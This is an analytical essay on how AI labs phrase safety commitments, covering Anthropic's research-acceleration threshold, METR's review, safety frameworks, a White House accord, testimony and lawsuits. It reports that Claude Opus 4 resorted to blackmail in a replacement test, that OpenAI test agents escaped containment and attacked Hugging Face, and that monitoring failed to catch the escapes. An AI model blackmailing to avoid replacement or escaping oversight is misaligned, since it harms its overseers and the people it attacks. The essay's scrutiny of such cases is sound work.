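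"Less than 2" was true of 1.97, but it implied a wider margin than there was. In Anthropic's example, a speed-up of 1.97 would make training about 76 times as effective in a year, compared with 81 at the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

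METR then made its own estimate. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The best estimate from its main benchmark index was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was roughly a 40 percent chance that the true figure was at least 2. So even with an unusually close look at the data,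 METR couldn't tell whether Anthropic had passed the threshold.

The choice of method added more uncertainty, since other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. But results on tasks with clear right answers may be a poor guide to harder and messier research.

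In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore can't check most of this evidence themselves. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It therefore reported that its evidence was both extensive and inconclusive, which a single grade such as "moderate confidence" would have hidden.

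Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, drew a firmer conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra judged from METR's public findings and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That judgment is reasonable because the policy sets a light burden of proof. A company that is probably close to double speed, and getting faster, has good grounds to expect a doubling even if it hasn't observed one.

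### Met by expectation

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The announcement appeared in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of a sale of new shares. In the passage, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

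Anthropic revised the passage twice in about two weeks. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met and deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold.

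In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold. As Zinner observes, both statements can be true, because the card was about one model and the filing was about the company's research as a whole. But an official who read only the card would have reached the opposite conclusion from an investor who read only the filing.

| Source | Outcome | Evidence |
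|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August, public version | Speed-up of less than 2 | Leading indicators |
| The same report, private version | Just below 2, but more than 2 is plausible | An estimate more likely too high than too low |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | About 2 on well-specified tasks | 11 weeks of access, a wide interval and heavy redactions |
| Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November | This model has not met the threshold | "Uncertain" |
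| Anthropic's filing, 10 November | The company has met the threshold | Expectations about future models and the overall rate of progress |

The filing states the most definite outcome but gives readers the least evidence for it. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The redactions kept METR from describing Anthropic's forecasts for future models, among other material. METR gave a less definite outcome, with a range, and explained what it couldn't publish. An official could use METR's figures to argue that the threshold was close, but would have to take Anthropic's word that it had reason to expect a doubling.

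Anthropic's word is some evidence here, because admitting that it has met a danger threshold invites closer scrutiny. But the company also has some incentive to admit it, because a warning to regulators that "AI is dramatically speeding up our research" may also be good news to potential investors.

It is also unclear what Anthropic must now do differently. At this threshold, its policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and stronger internal attacks on its own safeguards. The policy also requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has concluded that the company met the threshold but that Mythos 5.2 did not. It could read the policy as requiring outside review of its next report or as making it optional. In the filing,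 it wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications".

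## “Commitment”, “goal” and “expectation” in safety frameworks

Anthropic has met its threshold for automated research, and what it must do now depends largely on the verbs in its policy. Safety frameworks often use "guarantee", "commit" and "expect" together. A lab binds itself when it guarantees a result or commits to an action, but when it expects something, it is only saying what it thinks likely. An official who reads an expectation as a promise will overestimate what the lab has at stake.

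### Six verbs, from strongest to weakest

Labs seldom define these verbs. The glossary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explains "FLOP" and "Safeguards Report" but not "commitment". In ordinary use, the verbs rank roughly like this:

| Verb | What would break it | Who can tell | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The result doesn't happen, however hard the lab tried | Anyone who can observe the result | Compensation or a penalty, if a contract or law provides one |
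| Commit | The lab doesn't do what it promised | The lab, its reviewers, and outsiders if the action is public | Correction, criticism, or a fine if the law makes the promise binding |
| Will | The same, if the action is definite | The same | The same, though the lab can more easily say it was describing a plan |
| Intend | The lab never meant to do it | People who know the lab's real plans | Embarrassment, if the truth comes out |
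| Aim | The lab didn't try | People who can see how much effort it made | Usually an explanation |
| Expect | Nothing, though the lab misled readers if it didn't believe its own forecast | People who know what the lab believed | A new forecast |

The words that follow "will" can weaken a commitment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic writes that it "will publish" a risk report every three to six months, which anyone can check against the publication dates. It also writes that it "will strive to avoid" making its safety goals less ambitious just because it can't meet them, a promise it would break only if it made no serious effort to avoid doing so.

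Anthropic's main internal judge of policy breaches is its Responsible Scaling Officer, who also interprets the policy and approves decisions to release models. Staff can instead report a suspected breach to an executive who doesn't work under that officer. If the breach is real and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell its board and may tell the public. It also hires an outside reviewer about once a year, but only to check whether it followed its main procedures, such as publishing risk reports on time. The reviewer doesn't judge whether those reports are right.

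California's SB 53 allows fines for a lab that breaks its published framework. But Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. So breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy might not break the law. The two documents may not even cover the same dangers, because the policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as threats to human existence, while the statute's definition starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries.

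Anthropic's plans for automated research show how hard it can be to tell a commitment from a goal. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company writes that at the automated research threshold it "will" achieve an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for problems. A footnote describes this and the company's other plans as "commitments". But the same item appears in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents the policy's introduction describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the roadmap published in February gave January 2027 as the date for "moving towards" such a state.

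Williams and Freund read the promise as a commitment to pursue the goals. This reading fits the wording best, but it means Anthropic could miss every goal without breaking the promise, as long as it kept trying.

### The promise before February 2026

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect in May 2025. It opened with a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels".

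Anthropic also described what it would do if a dangerous model's safeguards weren't ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers, if these gave "the same level of assurance". If no temporary measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. If it couldn't protect the model from theft, it would delete the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security was adequate. Anthropic thought it would rarely need the harsher steps.

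This was a weaker commitment than the opening sentence suggests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were adequate, and the board could approve changes to the policy. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by employees who could get access to the weights, and put the standard into effect the same month. It argued that people were more likely to get dangerous help through a universal jailbreak than through a stolen model, and that few employees could steal one. That may be correct, but the commitment bound Anthropic very little because the company could change the standard in the month it took effect.

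In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower" its own requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that the risk it added would then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

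Williams and Freund describe how this exit widened. The original 2023 policy allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, extended it to any rival that met the conditions in the footnote.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) split the old promise into plans that the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will promote but "cannot commit to following" on its own.

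| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Don't train or deploy it | Delay it in two situations that depend on rivals; otherwise "strongly consider" pausing |
| Security against theft by governments | Required at the highest research threshold | Recommended to the industry |
| Overall risk from the company's models | No regular report | A risk report every three to six months |
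| Publishing a change to the policy | Before it takes effect | By the day it takes effect |

Anthropic has often used its power to change the policy, making four revisions between February and July 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter. In April, for example, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on changes to the policy, the power to request an external review of a risk report. Other changes loosened the policy. Anthropic previously had to show the full text of a risk report to all staff with ordinary clearance, but since July it has had to show it to at least 200 employees.

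The policy's main table lists thresholds alongside the company's plans and its recommendations. The row on known chemical and biological weapons, which includes the classifier pledge, reads in shortened form:

| Threshold | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use such weapons | Maintain or improve current protections. "We expect to continuously meet the criteria" in the next column, but "cannot make guarantees" about attackers who keep adapting | Make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |

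This row contains an expected outcome, a standard of evidence and a refusal to give a guarantee. Suppose someone finds a jailbreak that the classifiers can't stop, and the argument for safety no longer holds. Anthropic's expectation would have been wrong, but Anthropic would have broken a promise only if it had also let its protections weaken. An official who wanted to hold Anthropic to a commitment would have to rely on the word "maintain".

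Anthropic also omits the expectation from some rows. It says it expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage by its models, but doesn't say so for new kinds of weapons or automated research. On automated research, it expects only to "lead the industry" in practices that reduce risk. thezvi infers that where Anthropic doesn't say it expects to meet a standard, it presumably doesn't expect to. This seems a fair reading, and the threshold that Anthropic has since reached is one for which it doesn't state the expectation.

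### When Anthropic must delay

Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model in only two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it must wait until its own protection at least matches theirs, as far as it can judge.

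Neither situation covers a close rival with weak safeguards, which thezvi considers the most likely case. In April, Anthropic added that in cases like this it "would strongly consider pausing". It could keep that promise by seriously considering a pause and then deciding to carry on.

The two conditions also depend on evidence that Anthropic may never have. Labs keep their unreleased models and many of their safeguards secret, so Anthropic could easily be unsure whether it is in the lead or whether its rivals are careful. If it is unsure about both, it has no duty to delay.

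### What counts as a "strong argument"

"Strong argument" describes evidence, and Anthropic doesn't attach a probability to it. Suppose it means the argument has a 95 percent chance of being right. If a lab had passed all four of the policy's thresholds and made four independent arguments, there would be about a 19 percent chance that at least one was wrong (1 − 0.95⁴). An official might accept that risk for fraud but not for a pandemic.

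The old policy was no more exact, since Anthropic required a "compelling case" and "strong evidence" that a model was below a threshold. The bigger change is that under version 3.4, a failed argument forces a delay only in the two situations described above. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to act as though the model had passed the threshold, and add safeguards or restrict it.

As thezvi points out, Anthropic itself presumably decides whether it has made a strong argument. Readers who trust Anthropic with that decision might not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI with it. thezvi also concedes that giving the decision to a government would be dangerous, because the government could use a veto over releases as leverage for other purposes.

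Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It writes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment, and that outside bodies should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Until such bodies exist, it plans to give outside reviewers a nearly complete copy of some risk reports and ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. But they can't block a model, and the model may already be on sale when they comment.

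### A broken promise or a more honest one?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defends it as a more accurate account of what one company can promise. As Williams and Freund summarise the reasoning, if Anthropic stopped alone, it would fall behind and less careful developers could take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky considers the highest level of security currently impossible and prefers ambitious but achievable targets, because staff can organise their work around them.

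Later events somewhat support the point about incentives. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research, which did not require it to pause. At a similar threshold under version 2.2, it would have needed security strong enough to stop theft by governments, and it might have been slower to make the announcement. But if a company can admit to meeting a threshold with few consequences, the threshold also does little to slow it down.

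thezvi says the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Other critics recall Anthropic employees describing the policy as binding. thezvi argues that the old safety levels were useful to outsiders because they constrained Anthropic, or at least forced it to admit when it hadn't done what it promised. Version 3, by contrast, is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

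The footnote weakens this criticism, because a careful reader of version 2.2 would have known that the promise was conditional. But Anthropic didn't use the footnote. It rewrote the policy, even though it said in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". The footnote would have required Anthropic to acknowledge the danger and press for regulation, while an amendment needed only the board's approval, consultation with the trust, and publication. And if the new policy describes more accurately what Anthropic would do, the old one described it less accurately, which is much of the critics' complaint.

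Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exit clause, which would have tempted it to understate its marginal risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that it kept its existing protections.

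Williams and Freund are less happy about losing the credible warning that a pause would have sent to everyone else. A company that publishes a worrying report but carries on working will probably get less attention than one that stops. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some may now weaken theirs without adding risk reports in return. Williams and Freund suggest some firm promises that would burden Anthropic relatively little, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain level of ability.

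Their most important observation is that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless, but now starts with weaker ones, which it must strengthen only if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. As a result, Anthropic is no longer required to keep strong safeguards when nobody knows what its rivals are doing.

### Exit clauses at OpenAI and Google

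OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also made some of their safeguards depend on rivals by early 2025.

| | What opens the exit | What the lab must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to, and poses a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Announce the change, judge that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
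| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | No specific step |

OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check, because the company either announces a change or doesn't. The requirement to stay more protective than a rival is weaker than it sounds. If a rival's filter stopped half of all attacks, OpenAI could let its own filter's success rate fall from 95 percent to 51 percent and still meet the requirement. The only remaining constraint would be OpenAI's own judgement about the overall risk, and a lab can usually argue that it adds little to a danger a rival has already created.

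Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and wrote that its own use of them might depend on what others did. Anthropic adopted much the same position a year later, but had more to withdraw because it had originally promised more.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. Later reports list xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary.

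The accord contained four commitments and no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates in December, at a meeting with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

| Deadline | Promise | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Having no team |
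| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Having no auditor, though the audit need not have begun |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Announcing nothing |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Having no standards, however low |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have independent board members meet as a committee and check compliance | Not trying to hold the meeting |

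Most of these are definite actions with dates, which makes them easier to check than much of Anthropic's policy. But they are promises to set up a process, and a company could keep them all while its safeguards got worse. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor for either a few weeks of interviews or years of unrestricted access.

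Reporters disagree on what to call these promises. Stan calls them commitments, while Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling them "central goals" of a "nonbinding accord". "Goal" fits the board meeting, which the companies only aim to hold, but it is too weak for the promise to hire an auditor, which a company will either have kept or broken on 1 January.

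The companies do most of the checking themselves, through their staff, hired auditors and board committees. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The task force has taken a sterner tone, telling labs in October to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. A company that misses a deadline therefore risks bad publicity and the administration's displeasure, but not a fine under the accord.

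Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation. A binding version would need a minimum standard and a deadline for the audits. It would also need a stronger verb than "aim" for the board meeting, because a regulator would struggle to prove that a company hadn't aimed to hold one.

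## The same words in testimony, statutes and lawsuits

The White House accord carries no fines, but other US laws can already penalise a lab for what it says about safety. The legal risk depends largely on whom the lab addressed and how exact its words were. Executives have described their safeguards to Congress in general terms at little risk, while several states are now suing OpenAI over similar assurances to the public.

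### What executives told Congress

In his opening statement to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that before releasing a system OpenAI tests it extensively, consults outside experts, and "implements robust safety and monitoring systems". The phrase describes an activity and gives no failure rate. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) had described the model's safeguards as limited and warned that they "remain brittle in some cases". A senator who heard only the testimony would have missed that warning. Altman could have meant that the filters, monitoring and staff were robust together, even though the model itself was easy to trick.

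Altman also told the senators that GPT-4 was more likely to refuse harmful requests "than any other widely deployed model of similar capability". This claim is about the outcome, but it is only comparative. The system card made a similar comparison, reporting that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82 percent less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. With that reduction, GPT-4 would still comply with 9 percent of such requests if GPT-3.5 had complied with half of them, but with only 0.9 percent if GPT-3.5 had complied with 5 percent.

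Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three reforms they would make if they could. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, safety standards, and independent audits that would check a model against stated thresholds and "percentages of performance". He was therefore recommending that the law require more exact evidence than the opening statement had offered. Kennedy seems to have focused mainly on the agency, because he then asked whether Altman would be qualified to run it.

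Supporting a rule at a hearing doesn't commit a company to it. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

Altman gave the best-known answer of the 2023 hearing after Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about the effect of AI on jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear. Altman replied that the industry could do significant harm to the world, and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He told legislators how bad the outcome could be, but not how likely it was.

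In July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the same subcommittee that extrapolating from current systems suggested a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. He told the senators that this was based on a six-month study with biosecurity experts, but he gave no probability, and Anthropic kept the sensitive details private. In September, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced models. Amodei's warning was consistent with their proposal, though other witnesses had also called for regulation.

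The forecast is still hard to score. In May 2025, within the period Amodei's forecast covered, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that its new model would give dangerous help with such weapons. Being unable to rule out that danger neither confirms nor refutes a claim of "substantial risk".

In June 2025, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, argued to a House committee on competition with China that nobody would want an AI system to design its own successor if that system very occasionally tries blackmail. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs of one contrived test. In the test, the model learned that engineers were about to replace it and that one of them was having an affair, and it had few other ways to prevent the replacement. The same card called such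 extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit" in general. "Very occasionally" is a fair description of the model's behavior overall, but badly wrong for its behavior when someone threatens to replace it. A legislator needs both rates, because an AI system that designs its successor may well be facing replacement.

Legislators can also drop a lab's qualification. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations, and assessed "with high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic used the phrase as intelligence agencies do, to grade its evidence. Outside security researchers complained that the report had too little technical detail for them to check the attribution. Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, described the case as a foreign adversary using a commercial AI system,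 without mentioning confidence. The committee then invited Anthropic to testify, and Logan Graham, who led the company's team for testing dangerous abilities, appeared in December. Garbarino may have had other intelligence, but anyone who relied on the committee's version would have mistaken an assessment for an established fact.

A witness who knowingly lies to Congress about a material fact commits a crime. But a prosecutor would find it very hard to convict a witness for saying "robust", because the prosecutor would first have to show that the word had a definite meaning.

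### Praise and proof in advertising law

US courts have long distinguished statements of fact from vague praise, such as "the best coffee in town". They call such praise "puffery" and assume that no reasonable person relies on it. But a seller who states that a coffee "contains no caffeine" can be liable if that is false.

Context can turn a vague boast into a factual claim. In 2015 a federal judge in California let taxi companies sue Uber over the slogan "safest ride on the road". Uber had advertised its background checks and safety standards, so a reasonable reader could conclude that its rides were measurably safer than taxi rides. The judge dismissed claims over Uber's statements to journalists because they were not advertising. A lab could similarly be liable for calling a model "safer" on its sales page but not for using the same word in an interview.

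The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also has a substantiation policy that requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis before they make any claim that could be proved or disproved. The FTC decides how much evidence is reasonable by weighing the type of claim and product, the cost of getting evidence, the benefit if the claim is true, the harm if it is false, and what experts in the field would expect. This resembles Hill's principle that people should require more confidence when more is at stake.

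An advertiser that writes "tests prove" or "studies show" must have at least the level of proof that the words imply. A court applied similar reasoning in 1992 in Castrol's case against Quaker State, which had advertised that tests proved its motor oil protected engines better at start-up. The tests showed that the oil reached engine parts faster, but they found no reduction in wear, apparently because oil left over from the last drive protected the engine in the meantime. Castrol won by showing that the tests didn't establish the claim, and did not have to prove that Quaker State's oil was worse.

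A lab can make the same mistake if it tests a model's answers to single questions and advertises that "tests show" attackers can't misuse the model. System A passed 100 tests, so its lab could write "tests found no failures in 100 attempts" but not "tests show that the model fails less than once in 1,000 uses", since the result is compatible with a failure rate of 3 percent.

| Claim | Likely treatment | What the lab would need |
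|---|---|---|
| "Safety is core to our mission" | Puffery | Nothing |
| "Our safeguards are robust" | Probably puffery alone, but factual beside a description of what they do | Evidence for the meaning that the context suggests |
| "Safe for teenagers" | Often factual, because it implies that the lab knows of no serious danger to them | A reasonable basis beforehand |
| "Tests show that the filter stops jailbreaks" | Claim of proof | Tests that establish exactly this |
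| "A person reviews every flagged conversation" | Factual | Records that somebody did |

The last claim in the table mainly describes what the lab does. Courts can easily judge such claims under advertising law, because they can check conduct without estimating a probability.

The FTC also judges a claim by how a reasonable consumer would understand it or, if the ad targets a particular group, how a reasonable member of that group would. Companies that sue rivals over advertising often commission surveys to find out how consumers understand the ads. The survey suggested earlier, of what officials understand "robust" to mean, could therefore also serve as evidence in a lawsuit. A lab that wrote a system card for experts might be able to defend a technical word that would mislead the public. But the FTC doesn't assume that accurate text corrects a false headline, because many people read only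 the headline.

Under securities law, the evidence behind an opinion matters more. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares, isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. The court gave the example of a company that writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold for automated research appeared in a registration statement and was based on what the company expected from future models. The filing doesn't explain the basis for those expectations, and a court could ask about it if investors sued over the statement.

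### SB 53's ban on misleading statements

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. According to Fortune (2026), this second ban and the duty to follow a published framework made voluntary safety promises legally binding. The fine depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that breaks the first ban does not face the fine.

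The bans don't cover a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If a lab tests its model for one afternoon and sincerely claims that the model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, the attorney general could argue that the claim was unreasonable on so little evidence. If another lab tests for a year and honestly reports that the danger is very low, its statement would probably be protected even if it turned out to be wrong. A lab's evidence therefore matters legally even when its statement was only about the outcome.

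A statement about a low probability is hard to prove false. If a lab calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" and none happens, the true chance might have been one in a million or one in ten. The attorney general would do better to look for an internal estimate higher than the published one, or a warning the lab left out.

A true statement can also mislead, though not always about something material. Anthropic's public statement that AI had sped up its research by a factor of "less than 2" made its margin look wider than it was. But METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use were low, so an official would struggle to show that the wording hid a material risk.

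SB 53 doesn't limit the bans to advertising, so as written they also cover testimony. A lab could respond that California law has long protected statements made in legislative proceedings from most lawsuits.

The bans cover less than the word "safe" does, because they concern only harms large enough to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. They would not normally apply to telling parents that a chatbot is safe for their children, or to most claims about keeping test systems off the internet. State prosecutors have used older, broader laws for those.

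### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state had found that the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. He sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares.

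The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models while testing them and let them escape from a flawed environment. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that it involved about 700 AI agents. California says OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

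The deception claim concerns what OpenAI had told the public beforehand. According to the complaint's introduction, OpenAI assured the public of "robust monitoring", strictly controlled tests with "constant oversight", and test environments strong enough to contain the models. The introduction paraphrases these assurances rather than quoting OpenAI, so a court will need the original statements to decide whether they were puffery.

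In another California case, decided in 2022, a state appeals court upheld most of a penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. The court removed the part imposed for sales conversations, about $42 million, because nobody had shown what the company's representatives said in them.

"Constant oversight" looks like the easiest of OpenAI's alleged assurances to test, if the company said anything that definite. Records would show whether a person or automated system was watching throughout. The claim about strong test environments is harder to test. The escape proves that the environment failed, but a well-supported claim can still turn out wrong, so the warning signs in the weeks before July would matter a great deal.

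"Robust monitoring" is the easiest phrase for OpenAI to defend, because it could mean that the monitoring catches most escapes, that OpenAI had tested it thoroughly, or that the company had put a lot of staff and software into it. A delay of several days is strong evidence against the first meaning but weaker evidence against the other two. OpenAI could also point out that it disclosed in February, in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, that it reviewed internal use of its models only afterwards. California could answer that few members of the public read system cards.

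OpenAI can't rely on SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, because the exception applies only to that law's own bans. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that the public was likely to be deceived. It generally doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was deceived.

California also accuses OpenAI of holding back information after the attack. The company told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, Xinhua reports. Disclosing a third of the incidents would mislead readers who thought the list was complete, but less so if OpenAI had presented it as a selection. Neither number is a failure rate, since 80 incidents in 1,000 tests would be far worse than 80 in 10 million. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas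 with only public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described some of the incidents in general terms.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found. OpenAI also said it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). These steps are relevant to whether the danger continues, which matters for the nuisance claim, but they don't answer the charge that OpenAI's assurances before the attack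 were misleading. The argument about other labs doesn't answer it either, unless those labs gave the public similar assurances.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and return money it obtained improperly. The state also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation. At that rate, 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, and courts can count far more than 400. Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million at $1,250 per violation because the courts counted some 240,000 violations.

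The state's own language is not always precise. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, refers to OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". That could mean that the tests were likely to cause serious harm, or that OpenAI had too little evidence that they wouldn't. The remedy would depend on the meaning, since stronger barriers would address a high chance of escape, while better monitoring and testing would address not knowing how likely escape was.

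### Other suits and the FTC inquiry

Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses them of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings while marketing it to the public, including children. It also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. That would give an executive who approves a safety claim much more to lose than a fine on the company would.

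PPC Land quotes two of the statements at issue, which the law may treat very differently. OpenAI described safety as "core to our mission", which is probably puffery. It also told parents in LinkedIn advertisements that "always-on teen safety protections" were built into ChatGPT, and a court can check whether those protections existed and were always on.

Florida's evidence includes an international study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors or misrepresented the news in about 45 percent of answers about world events. The study is good evidence against a claim of reliability, but it provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT's protections for teenagers worked.

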